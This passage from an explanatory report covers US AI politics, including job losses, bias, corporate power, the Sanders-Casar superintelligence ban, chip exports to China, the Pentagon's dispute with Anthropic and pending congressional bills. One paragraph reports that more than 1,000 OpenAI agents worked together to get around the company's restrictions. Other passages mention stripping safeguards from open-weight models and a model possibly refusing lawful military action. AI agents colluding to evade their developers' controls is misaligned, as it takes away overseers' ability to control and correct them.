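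The number of jobs at stake is very uncertain. An October 2025 report from Sanders's office warned that AI could eliminate nearly 100 million American jobs, but his staff got the figure by asking ChatGPT which jobs AI could do. Better evidence comes from payroll records, which Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen used in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025). They found that employment among 22-to-25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13% since late 2022 relative to less exposed occupations. Other causes, such as a slump in technology hiring, may explain part of that. The finding is also hard to reconcile with Union Label's claim that nearly 80% of the most exposed workers earn less than $38,000 a year, since many of the exposed young people were software developers, who typically earn more.

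Union contracts affect how employers use AI, but they do little about catastrophic risk, because a developer can train a dangerous model without replacing any workers. Union leaders also object to the speed of AI development. At the press conference, the AFL-CIO's president, Liz Shuler, called the race to advance AI without guardrails "reckless and dangerous".

### Automated discrimination

Civil-rights groups such as the American Civil Liberties Union, the NAACP and the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights fear that software will repeat old discrimination on a larger scale. A program trained on a company's past hiring decisions can pick up the prejudices behind them, and a rejected applicant may never find out that a program made the decision.

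In a 2024 study, Wilson and Caliskan changed the names on otherwise identical résumés and asked three language models to match them to jobs. The models favored white-associated names in 85% of the tests and female-associated names in 11%. The experiment did not follow real applicants, so it does not show how many missed out on a job because of the models' rankings.

There are also documented cases in housing and policing. The tenant-screening company SafeRent agreed in 2024 to pay about $2.3 million to settle claims that its scores disadvantaged Black and Hispanic renters with housing vouchers, though it denied wrongdoing. Detroit paid $300,000 to Robert Williams, a Black man whom police arrested after face-recognition software wrongly matched him to a shoplifter.

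The worst error rate was in public benefits. Between 2013 and 2015, a computer system in Michigan accused tens of thousands of people of unemployment fraud. The state later reviewed 22,427 cases that the system had decided without human involvement and found that 93% of the accusations were wrong. By then, some people had lost wages and tax refunds. The program was much simpler than a modern AI model. A more accurate system might have made fewer mistakes, but officials would also have been more tempted to trust it.

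The groups want independent tests for bias before and after an organization starts using a system, notice to the people it evaluates, a human to appeal to, and a right to sue. Biden's AI Bill of Rights included much of this but was not legally binding.

People worried about AI discrimination and people worried about AI catastrophe both want outsiders to be able to inspect a system before a company releases it, although a bias audit would not reveal whether a model can help someone make a pathogen. They differ more on evidence, because researchers can count the victims of discrimination, while a policy against catastrophe has to work before there are any victims.

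### Control by a few companies

Anti-monopoly writers think the root danger is that a few companies control the computing power, data and cloud services that everyone else needs to build AI. Two main proponents of this view are the AI Now Institute, a research group in New York, and Lina Khan, who chaired the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) under Biden. Khan warned in a 2023 New York Times essay that AI could further entrench the largest technology companies.

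Synergy Research Group estimated that Amazon, Microsoft and Google had about 63% of the world cloud infrastructure market in mid-2025. They also invest in the AI developers that rent their computers. By January 2025, Microsoft had put about $13 billion into OpenAI, and Amazon $8 billion into Anthropic. FTC staff reported that month that such deals required developers to spend a large share of the money on the investor's cloud. This returned part of the investment as sales and made it harder for the developer to switch to a rival cloud provider.

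Khan's remedy was to enforce existing antitrust and consumer law. AI Now goes further and wants to shift the burden of proof from the public to companies, which would have to show that their systems are not doing harm.

Breaking up the large AI companies could raise or lower the risk of catastrophe. Three large developers are easier to inspect than thirty, and more competition might push each of them to release models before testing them properly. But a few very rich companies can lobby more effectively against inspection, and a flaw in a model that nearly everyone uses could do damage everywhere at once.

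### Is extinction a distraction?

The critics of the 2023 pause letter included Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and two of their co-authors on a well-known paper about language models. These four accused the letter of ignoring harms including the exploitation of workers, the taking of data without permission, and the concentration of power. Critics like them also suspect that warnings about all-powerful AI serve as advertising for the companies that sell it.

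In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested whether talk of extinction makes people worry less about present harms. In their experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain, reading about existential risk made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about harms such as bias and misinformation. This is good evidence about readers but weaker evidence about legislators and foundations, who have limited time and money and may have to choose which risks to address.

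The break-ins by AI agents in 2026 also made loss of control seem less speculative. In OpenAI's case, more than 1,000 agents worked together to get around the company's restrictions. Progressives could now describe loss of control in familiar terms, as a company failing to control a dangerous product.

### How Sanders joined the two problems

Sanders's October 2025 report was about automation and jobs. In a later Guardian article, *AI poses unprecedented threats. Congress must act now*, he added a "very real fear" that superintelligent AI could replace humans in controlling the planet. Geoffrey Hinton, an AI pioneer, had told him it was only a matter of time before AI became smarter than people.

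In March 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed a moratorium on new data centers "to ensure the safety of humanity", according to his office's announcement, *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*. Construction could resume once Congress passed a law protecting working families, civil rights and the future of humanity. The bill also cited the 2023 pause letter, which Gebru and Bender had criticized from the left.

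In June he turned to ownership. His American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act would impose a one-time 50% tax on AI companies, which they would pay in stock. He estimated that the resulting public fund would be worth $7 trillion and could pay every American more than $1,000 a year, according to Beecher Local's *Sanders bill would give U.S. stake in AI companies* (2026). That is about $20,000 in shares per person, with a yearly payout of about 5%. The tax would apply to AI companies with gross receipts of at least $200 million, so it would reach well beyond the giants, as Reason's *Bernie Sanders Proposes AI Tax To Give Everyone $1,000 a Month* (2026) reported. (The payment would be yearly, despite that title.)

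Sanders argues that AI is built on humanity's collective knowledge, so humanity should share the wealth. Critics quoted by Beecher Local called the idea "nutty" and predicted that companies would move abroad. Public ownership could also conflict with his safety aims, because voters might be less willing to slow AI companies down if everyone's yearly payment depended on those companies' profits.

On September 3, Sanders and Greg Casar, the Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, announced a bill to stop "AI oligarchs from building machines humans cannot control", according to *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sanders's office. The phrase combines the fear of concentrated power with the fear of losing control of AI. They argued that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had each promised to stop if their models became too dangerous,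 but were racing ahead anyway.

Corporate power and loss of control over AI are related problems, but solving one would not necessarily solve the other. For example, a publicly owned laboratory could still lose control of its model, and a model that obeyed its owner perfectly could make that owner more powerful than any government.

Sanders called AI a "national emergency" in a Senate speech on December 2. He said it threatened jobs, privacy, democracy and children's emotional well-being, but his greatest concern was the future of humanity, according to *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban* (Giella, 2026). Only the president can formally declare such an emergency, so the speech had no legal effect. *Bernie Sanders declared AI a national emergency* (Gioino, 2026) reports that he will reintroduce the ban in January, when he is also set to chair the Senate's health,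 education and labor committee. The chairmanship will let him hold hearings on AI and jobs, but the ban went to the Commerce Committee, which has not acted on it.

### What the ban would do

The two sponsors introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on September 23, 2026. The bill treats AI systems differently depending on what they can do and how much computing power went into their training.

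| System | Definition | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence | Outperforms people in most domains or tasks, or can plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity | Permanent ban |
| System with a "precursor" trait | Has any one of six traits, including the ability to automate AI research, hack into computers, deceive people, alter its own functions or help design weapons | Nobody may develop, possess, fund or deploy it |
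| Advanced AI | Took at least 10^25 operations to train | Immediate pause until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence is fully staffed and has written rules |

After the pause, companies that build or sell advanced AI would need a charter from the department (Stan, 2026, *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*). They would also have to submit plans before development and get approval before public release (Roll Call, 2026, *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders*). The bill's computing threshold is a tenth of the main threshold in Biden's order.

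People who break the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, which the sponsors compare to the penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. In their September 3 announcement, the sponsors also promised a "corporate death penalty." The criminal penalties cover reckless violations as well as deliberate ones, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026).

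Some employees of AI companies support the bill. Swante Scholz, a Google DeepMind engineer speaking for himself, said the most likely outcome of the current path was "an existential catastrophe for humanity", according to Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026).

### Objections and replies

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who has long wanted a federal AI agency, opposed the ban on the day Sanders announced it. In *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Marcus (2026) accepts that a temporary pause may be necessary, but thinks a permanent ban in America alone would leave the country behind. He also calls the proposal naive about how hard it is to measure AI's abilities, and says it neglects current harms, a criticism also made of the pause letter. He prefers a rule suggested by Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute that would let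 developers build more powerful systems once they had shown an independent authority that they could control them. This is close to AI Now's demand that companies prove their products safe.

The precursor traits are the weakest part of the bill. Its sponsors say today's models can already automate AI research and hack into computers. Reason points out that, if so, the bill would outlaw models already in use. The way the pause ends is also a problem, because a president could extend the pause indefinitely by leaving jobs in the new department empty.

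Casar has offered a narrower alternative, a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that repeatedly designs better AI. He thinks some Republicans might support it. Some people want other countries to agree first, and the sponsors reply that their bill would direct the government to seek international agreements. Sanders concedes that the experts' fears may be misplaced but says he "would rather be safe than sorry". That argument supports a pause better than a permanent ban, since a pause would do less harm if the fears are wrong.

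Other critics think progressives overlook what AI could do for poor people, who often can't afford a tutor, a lawyer or a specialist doctor. In a World Bank trial in Nigeria, secondary-school students who spent six weeks in after-school sessions with an AI tutor gained about 0.3 standard deviations on a test of English, digital skills and knowledge of AI. That gain would move an average student past about 12% of their classmates. Teachers guided the sessions, so the result also supports the unions' view that AI should assist teachers rather than replace them.

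Casar says he is excited about "medical breakthroughs" and that the bill would not pause all AI. But the pause would still cover a lot, since outside estimates put the training of GPT-4, the 2023 model behind the Nigerian tutor, at about twice the bill's threshold. Progressives have a stronger reply on ownership, because a helpful tutor does less for poor families if one company controls it and can raise the price.

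Pro-growth Democrats want to build as well as regulate. In *Abundance* (2025), Ezra Klein and Derek Thompson argue that well-meant rules have stopped Democratic states from building enough housing and clean energy. Pennsylvania's Democratic governor, Josh Shapiro, welcomed Amazon's plan to spend at least $20 billion on data centers in his state. Such Democrats think a national moratorium would mean losing construction jobs and tax revenue to address dangers that safety rules could handle directly. Sanders responds that Congress has not passed those rules, and that companies will have little reason to accept them if construction continues in the meantime.

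## Does competition with China cut across party lines?

Politicians in both parties want the United States to stay ahead of China in AI, and many have worked together to oppose the Trump administration on chip exports. They disagree about whether staying ahead requires loosening safety rules at home. Republican voters care more about staying ahead than Democratic voters do, though many Republicans would still accept stricter rules.

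### The race argument

Trump and David Sacks have both cited China as a reason not to slow down AI development. The argument is that advanced AI will decide which countries have military and economic power, and that China is close behind the United States. Restraining American developers may therefore let China take the lead, which would leave the world in more danger.

Hacking gives some support to the premise about power. In September and October 2026, an attacker broke into several of South Korea's largest banks. According to the House Homeland Security Committee (2026), public reports traced the attack to a Chinese open-source hacking tool running on a model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. But the attacker didn't need the world's best model, so the case does not show that a lead of a few months makes a country more powerful.

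The committee also disputes the assumption that Chinese models are "safely six months behind" in cybersecurity. In September an American developer reported that a new model from the Chinese company Zhipu could build complete cyberattacks about as well as Mythos Preview, the hacking-capable model that Anthropic had restricted five months earlier. That puts China close behind on this skill, but a five-month gap is not very different from six. In a June 2026 Pew Research Center survey of 3,488 American adults, 36% said China was more advanced in AI and 12% said the United States was (*What Americans think about the global AI race*, 2026).

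Whether new safety rules raise the total risk depends on how much they reduce America's chance of leading and how dangerous a Chinese lead would be. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of an AI catastrophe is 5% if America leads without the rules and 3% if it leads with them. Suppose also that America's chance of leading is 90% without the rules, 80% if they cause a short delay, and 50% if they cause a long one.

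| Policy | Chance that America leads | Total risk if a Chinese lead carries a 10% risk | Total risk if a Chinese lead carries a 5% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| No new rules | 90% | 5.5% | 5.0% |
| Rules with a short delay | 80% | 4.4% | 3.4% |
| Rules with a long delay | 50% | 6.5% | 4.0% |

With no new rules and a 10% risk under China, the total risk is 0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 10% = 5.5%. In this example, the rules increase the total risk only if they cause a long delay and a Chinese lead would be twice as dangerous as an unregulated American one. People who mainly fear loss of control may doubt that a Chinese lead would be that much more dangerous, since a model nobody can control is dangerous whoever built it. There is more reason to believe it would be if the fear is what Beijing would do with a model that obeyed it.

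The table also assumes that China would carry on whatever America did. *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (Wasil and Durgin, 2024) presents evidence that it might not. Computer scientists at Peking University had written that an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself, would be catastrophic by default. A Chinese standards body had told companies to be cautious with models that could deceive people or copy themselves. Both governments signed the 2023 Bletchley Declaration, which mentions the danger of losing control of AI. If China would slow down too, America could slow down without necessarily losing its lead.

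Hawks reply that such statements aren't binding. Wasil and Durgin looked only for statements that acknowledged extreme risks, so their collection can't show how common the worry is in Beijing. Hawks can also point out that Zhipu published its model's weights and that, according to the House committee, anyone can strip out the safeguards with a few thousand dollars' worth of computing.

The committee found that much of China's apparent progress comes from capabilities its developers extracted from American models by using fraudulent accounts to collect the models' answers. If that is right, faster progress in America also speeds up China, which weakens the argument for building faster. Hawks who accept this tend to conclude that American developers need better security, which may mean more rules for those developers.

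Hawks also value a lead because it gives a country time. One that is five months ahead can spend up to five months testing a model and still release it first. But this is an argument for racing only if someone intends to use the time for testing.

### Hawks who wanted safety rules

Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence in 2018, under a Republican president, and Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, chaired it. In their 2021 final report, the commissioners warned that America was "not prepared to defend or compete in the AI era". They wanted the country to stay at least two generations ahead of China in chipmaking, to affirm that only humans may authorize the use of nuclear weapons, and to seek the same promise from China and Russia.

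The Biden administration adopted the idea of keeping a lead over China in chips. In October 2022 it restricted sales to China of the most advanced AI chips and the machines that make them, building on narrower limits from Trump's first term. It tightened the rules a year later, after Nvidia had designed slightly weaker chips that the rules did not cover. In January 2023 most House Democrats joined the Republicans in voting to set up a select committee on China, which passed 365 to 65.

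In April 2024, Republican senators Mitt Romney and Jerry Moran, Democrat Jack Reed, and Angus King, an independent who caucuses with the Democrats, argued for regulating AI companies on national security grounds. In a framework on extreme risks, quoted by Wasil and Durgin, they warned that "foreign adversaries, terrorists, and less sophisticated bad actors" could misuse frontier AI. The framework covered biological, chemical, cyber and nuclear weapons, and the senators proposed requiring developers to get a license before releasing the most capable models. That December they turned it into a bill, the Preserving American Dominance in AI Act. It did not pass, and Romney retired in January 2025.

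The senators and Sacks could agree on all the facts about China and still disagree about licensing. Sacks thinks licensing would cause delays that help China, while the senators saw it as a way to keep China's hackers from using an American model.

### The fight over Nvidia's chips

China hawks in both parties have opposed Trump over chip exports. In April 2025 his administration stopped Nvidia from selling China the H20, a weakened chip made for the Chinese market, but it reversed that decision in July. In December Trump said that Nvidia could also sell the much more powerful H200, with the government taking 25% of the revenue. That autumn the Senate had passed a proposal by the Republican Jim Banks and the Democrat Elizabeth Warren to make chipmakers serve American customers first, but congressional leaders left it out of the final defense bill.

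Banks tried again in July 2026 and got his AI Overwatch Act into the Senate's draft of the next defense bill, according to WBIW's *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026). On September 23, Warren and two other Senate Democrats held a news conference to pressure Trump while he was meeting China's leader, Xi Jinping, according to Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026).

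A scandal then gave the hawks many more allies. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, stepped down in November after reports of a relationship with a businesswoman whom US authorities suspect of spying for China. Beijing denies this. She had been an executive at Megaspeed, an Nvidia partner that the US government suspects of helping China get restricted chips. House Speaker Mike Johnson said Congress was moving toward a consensus on limiting exports, according to Reuters' *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction* (2026). Lawmakers were pushing at least four bills.

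| Bill | What it would do |
|---|---|
| AI Overwatch Act | Give Congress more power over exports of advanced AI chips |
| Chip Security Act | Make companies track where their chips are, to catch smugglers |
| Match Act | Press allies to restrict sales and servicing of chipmaking machines bound for China |
| Remote Access Security Act | Let the Commerce Department stop Chinese firms from renting Nvidia chips in data centers abroad |

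Huang returned to his job after Trump vouched for him, according to *Trump Just Got Handed a Warning From Both Parties* (Nash, 2026). But on December 3, Tim Scott, the Republican chair of the Senate Banking Committee, backed the chip measures for the first time, according to *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (Political Wire, 2026). *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that his approval was the last that leaders needed to add three of the bills to the defense package. A senior House Republican released the text on December 8, according to *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026).

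The Overwatch Act would block sales to China of chips in the class of Nvidia's Blackwell for at least 18 months. It would not undo Trump's most disputed decision, which was to allow sales of the H200 case by case, because that chip is a generation older. Trump could veto the package only by rejecting the annual defense bill.

Republicans' support is better evidence of cross-party agreement than Democrats' support, because Democrats also gain from attacking Trump. But some Republicans may have changed their position only because the scandal made Nvidia hard to defend, and not all have changed it. In *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), Tiahrt, a former Republican congressman, argued for leaving the chip measures out of the bill to protect the American chip industry.

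Nvidia's defenders say that selling chips to China keeps developers there dependent on American technology, and that a ban would push China to make better chips of its own. That may happen eventually, but Reuters reported that Chinese AI companies responded to the scandal by trying to rent Nvidia-powered computing outside China, which suggests they can't easily replace Nvidia's chips yet.

### Chinese models in American companies

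Export controls limit what China can buy but do not stop Americans from using Chinese models. On November 20, 2026, the Republican chairs of the House homeland security and China committees, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, published a report on American companies that build products with Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download. Its examples were Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor. The companies use these models because they are cheap, easy to customize and nearly as good as the best American ones.

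The chairmen compare the models to network equipment from the Chinese company Huawei. A House committee warned about Huawei in 2012, but small phone companies kept buying its equipment, and Congress later had to fund a $5 billion program to remove it. A model may be harder to remove, because people can copy, alter and rename it until nobody knows where it came from.

The report's 12 recommendations include barring Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and listing the AI components inside a product, according to *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026). These would be new rules for American businesses, proposed by Republicans who take the race with China seriously.

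The chairmen also want an American open-weight program to compete with China's. That could reduce companies' dependence on China, but it would conflict with the report's warning about misuse. Attackers could strip the safeguards from a powerful American model as easily as from Zhipu's, and Chinese developers could download it too.

### Safety or the lead?

Pollsters get different answers depending on how clearly they state the downsides of caution. In December 2025, *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reported a Fox News survey of 1,001 registered voters. Change Research, a polling firm that works mostly for Democrats and progressive groups, surveyed 2,702 voters in April 2026 for *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (Swartz, 2026). *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) quotes Politico's summary of its September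 2026 poll of more than 2,000 adults.

| Published account | How it describes the choice | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Balara | "a careful approach to developing AI to manage potential risks" or "rapid advancement to stay ahead of countries like China" | About 80% careful, 20% rapid |
| Swartz | Stricter rules, "even if it means potentially ceding the lead in AI to China" | A majority for stricter rules |
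| Goddard | Whether it is "acceptable to slow down and potentially fall behind" to reduce the risk to humanity | Split |

As Balara describes them, the Fox options mention no downside to being careful, so a voter could choose caution and still expect America to win. Change Research and Politico both mentioned falling behind. Support for caution was lower in Politico's poll, even though 63% of its respondents saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity. The Politico poll also came later and surveyed all adults, so wording may not explain the whole difference.

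The wording of a question can also create alarm about China. In its *National Tracking Poll* (2025), conducted in February 2025, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation told 2,076 registered voters that China's rapid advances had brought its latest models "on par with those developed in the U.S." Two of the three answers it then offered expressed worry, and 47% chose the threat to national security, 30% chose the threat to the economy and jobs, and 23% were not concerned. In the Pew survey, which made no such claim about China, 43% said it was extremely or very important for America to lead the world in AI.

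Republicans and Democrats differ more on how important it is for the US to lead in AI than on how dangerous AI is. Pew found that 54% of Republicans and 34% of Democrats considered American leadership extremely or very important. *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) reports that 60% of Trump voters and 70% of Kamala Harris's voters in the Politico poll saw at least a moderate chance that AI would destroy humanity. Trump voters were closely divided on how to respond, with 44% saying development should pause and 40% saying it should continue because of the benefits. Among Harris voters, 58% favored a pause and 28% favored continuing.

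Republicans polled by Change Research also leaned toward stricter rules, but perhaps less in 2026 than in 2025. In March 2025, a majority of them wanted stricter rules even if American companies became less competitive globally. For the April 2026 poll, which named China in the question, Swartz reported only that more Republicans favored regulation than opposed it. Any drop in support may be due to the mention of China or to a change in Republicans' views during the year.

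### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The Pentagon began using Anthropic's Claude models in 2024. Anthropic's terms banned "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans", according to the court opinion summarized in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered his department to put "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. He met Anthropic's Dario Amodei on February 24 and gave him three days to agree. Anthropic refused.

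On February 27 Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. On March 3 Hegseth formally declared the company a supply-chain risk, meaning a supplier whose products could endanger national security. The government also barred defense contractors from doing business with Anthropic, even on work unrelated to the military, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

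Anthropic sued in two courts because Hegseth had relied on two laws. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled for the company on August 27, finding that the government had unconstitutionally punished it for its speech. She called the government's evidence "slim".

On September 25, the federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the designation under the other law. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department had "ample support" for treating Claude as a security risk. At the earlier hearing, he and Judge Neomi Rao had suggested that a model's unpredictability and the government's distrust of its supplier could justify the label, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. That reasoning could apply to almost any frontier model whose developer had fallen out with the government.

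On October 13, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling lets the Pentagon punish companies for refusing its demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). Morse (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*) expects the full court to agree, because it has reversed panel rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018. The case was still open in November.

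Pro-Trump conservatives have mostly backed Hegseth. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a pro-Trump think tank, accepted that courts should review national-security decisions, but argued in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026) that the military can't depend on a supplier that "reserves control over lawful military uses of its technology". The judges divided less clearly by party. Trump appointed both judges in the majority and Biden appointed Lin, but George H. W. Bush appointed the dissenter in Washington, Karen LeCraft Henderson. The 2026 Axios Harris poll suggests that Republican voters haven't turned on Anthropic.

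The race with China can be used to argue for either side of this dispute. One hawk may think that no company should limit what the military does with a decisive technology, while another may think it reckless to take one of America's best models away from the armed forces as China catches up. A month after Hegseth's declaration, Anthropic was sharing Mythos with the government.

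## Where do members of Congress stand, and what did the 2026 elections change?

Republicans in Congress speak more favorably of AI than Democrats do, but few members of either party have said much in public about catastrophic AI risk. Members of both parties proposed safety bills for frontier models in 2026, but none had become law by early December. Democrats won both houses in November, so they will soon control which AI bills come to a vote. There is little evidence that AI decided the elections.

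### What members say

Anusha Mathur sorted 256 members by their public statements and bills for *I Tried to Document How Every Member of Congress Feels About AI*, published by the Washington news site NOTUS. In June 2026, nearly 70% of the Republicans she could place were generally positive about AI, and fewer than 15% were critical. Of the Democrats she could place, nearly 60% were generally critical, and fewer than 15% were positive.

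Newsweek scored every sitting member from 1 (skeptic) to 5 (booster) and found a much narrower divide. In *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026), it reported that the party averages were close on safety, jobs, regulation and national security, and far apart only on data centers, where Republicans averaged 3.64 and Democrats 1.97. Mathur's method may explain part of the discrepancy, because she counted support for building AI infrastructure as a positive view of AI. Her example is Senator Mike Lee of Utah, who had called for easier permits. A senator who wants data centers built quickly may also want the government to test the models that run in them.

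*What Washington Says About AGI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, looks more directly at catastrophic risk. It used one AI model to collect every member's public statements and another to score how seriously each member takes artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most mental work as well as people can. The post names 21 members who take it seriously: ten Democrats, ten Republicans and Bernie Sanders, an independent.

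Those Democrats and Republicans worry about different things. By the author's labels, Sanders and nine of the ten Democrats had expressed at least some concern about safety, compared with four of the ten Republicans. The other Republicans mostly talked about China. Representative Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat, said that even a one-in-a-thousand chance of human extinction was too large to ignore. Senator Mike Rounds, a Republican and an early critic of Biden's AI order, warned that "bad guys" could use AI to create pandemics.

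The numbers are small, and the author calls the scores noisy. The search also found no substantial statement about AI from 151 members, more than a quarter of Congress. They may have no view or may not want to share one.

### Public statements and private views

Members also adjust what they say in public. When Mathur emailed offices to check her labels, so many Democrats objected to "critical" that she moved about a dozen of them to "mixed". Only one Republican office asked for a change, and it wanted its member listed as very positive. Dave Min, a California Democrat, had warned at a roundtable that "we're going to have a revolution on our hands", but his reply to Mathur began with AI's "tremendous innovation" before turning to its dangers. Min may sincerely believe both, but Darrell West of the Brookings Institution told Mathur that AI money in elections affects how members behave.

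Some Republicans may be more worried about AI than they admit, since their president opposes strict rules. Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, told the Senate in September that every member he had talked to, in either party, thought Congress needed to act, though he was promoting a bill and had a reason to exaggerate. But briefings on powerful models had alarmed some House Republicans by April. Andy Ogles of Tennessee called one "rather frightening", and August Pfluger of Texas asked for guardrails, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic meet with House committee over advanced cyber models* (2026).

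Lawmakers who fear AI can also fear very different things. At a House subcommittee roundtable that month, one Democrat worried that federal workers were giving sensitive data to chatbots, and a Republican asked about pornographic images that use a real person's likeness. Another Republican, John McGuire of Virginia, feared that a model might judge a use of lethal force immoral and stop the military from carrying it out, according to *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026), from Rep. Min's office. Someone who wants models to have firm limits could find that possibility reassuring.

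There is less evidence about the aides who draft the laws. The Institute for Family Studies' *New Survey Reveals Majority of Congressional Aides Favor Federal-State Hybrid* (2026) reports that 57% of the House and Senate aides surveyed wanted a combination of federal and state AI rules. That figure combines the parties, so it doesn't show whether Republican aides disagree with the leaders who have tried to override state laws.

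### The first Senate hearings

Some assumptions that members share seem to have come from the industry. Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, studied 15 hours of testimony by 21 witnesses at six hearings that a Senate Judiciary subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024. She grouped short passages of the testimony by theme. Technology companies supplied the largest group of witnesses.

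Leach identifies three claims that senators repeated from company representatives: that AI will bring enormous benefits, that nobody can stop it, and that American companies must build it so that it reflects American values. Senators sometimes dropped the companies' caveats. For example, Sam Altman of OpenAI said that AI might one day help to cure cancer, but that his current systems could not. At the next hearing, the subcommittee's chair, Democrat Richard Blumenthal, listed curing cancer among AI's "enormously productive uses".

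Leach also argues that the belief in inevitability kept senators from considering rules that would slow AI down. Blumenthal said of a pause, "I don't think it's going to happen," but that may have been a prediction rather than a reason to give up on regulation, since he and Josh Hawley made their licensing proposal later that year. Leach chooses representative quotations instead of counting how often each idea came up, and the senators she quotes as sharing the three ideas are all Democrats. Her study is therefore better evidence of the industry's influence on Democrats than of any difference between the parties.

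### The bills

Several later bills would let the government keep a model off the market, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that nobody can stop AI. The table leaves out the Sanders-Casar ban on superintelligence.

| Proposal | Sponsors | What it would do | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Risk Evaluation Act | Hawley (Republican), Blumenthal (Democrat) | Bar developers from releasing advanced models unless they take part in Energy Department testing | Introduced in 2025; not passed |
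| Senate testing plan | John Thune (Republican), Amy Klobuchar (Democrat) | Make companies test for catastrophic risks and report them | Talks stalled in September |
| AI Emergency Button Act | John Kennedy (Republican) | Create a "kill switch" for AI | Blocked in the Senate in September |
| AI Risk Management and Security Act | Warner and Brian Schatz (Democrats) | Create a safety board with enforceable standards and early access to new models | Blocked in the Senate on September 29 |
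| FRONTIER Act | Jay Obernolte (Republican), Lori Trahan (Democrat) | Stop states from adding their own rules on risk transparency, outside audits and incident reports | Not passed |
| Revised FRONTIER Act | Trahan | Let a new regulator evaluate models and block dangerous ones, without binding federal safety standards | Published November 19 |
| MONITOR Act | Adam Schiff (Democrat) | Require a new regulator's approval before release of an advanced model | Not passed |
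| SAFE AI Act | One Republican among its backers | Put government evaluators inside AI companies, make developers liable for their models' unintended actions, and allow limits on how fast capabilities grow | Discussion draft |

Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) compares the last three bills. All would put the new regulator in the Commerce Department and leave stronger state laws in force. Ted Cruz, who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, wants a federal law to deal with the "patchwork" of state rules, so Congress may find it as hard to agree on how to treat state laws as on how to treat frontier models.

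The Thune-Klobuchar talks ran into trouble over how strict the rules should be. Gold (2026) reported the disagreement in *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks*, days before two different accounts of the plan appeared on September 14. Basu described a fairly narrow plan for testing and reporting, while Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, relayed a Reuters report about a more ambitious draft that would impose a duty of care, let the government block unsafe models and override state AI laws. The negotiators probably hadn't settled on one version. On September 29, Cruz and Klobuchar both said the talks were at a standstill, according to Everett and Gold (2026) in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*.

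Later that day, Warner tried to pass his own bill by unanimous consent, a shortcut that fails if any senator objects (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*). Under the bill, frontier developers would have to give the new board access to each model at least 45 days before release. Trump's June order asks for up to 30 days, and only from companies that volunteer. Developers would also need safety plans and would have to report safety incidents within 30 days, or within 72 hours if national security was in imminent danger.

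Cruz objected, saying the bill would give the board and the Commerce Department too much power and that he would prefer a role for "independent judges", according to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026). His objection doesn't show how the other 99 senators would have voted. Objections blocked members of both parties. Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, had also asked for unanimous consent and been stopped by an objection, according to The Express Tribune's *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026). Hawley and Blumenthal had pressed congressional leaders to hold a vote on their AI bill, according to Solender (2026), in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*.

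### Johnson and the divided Democrats

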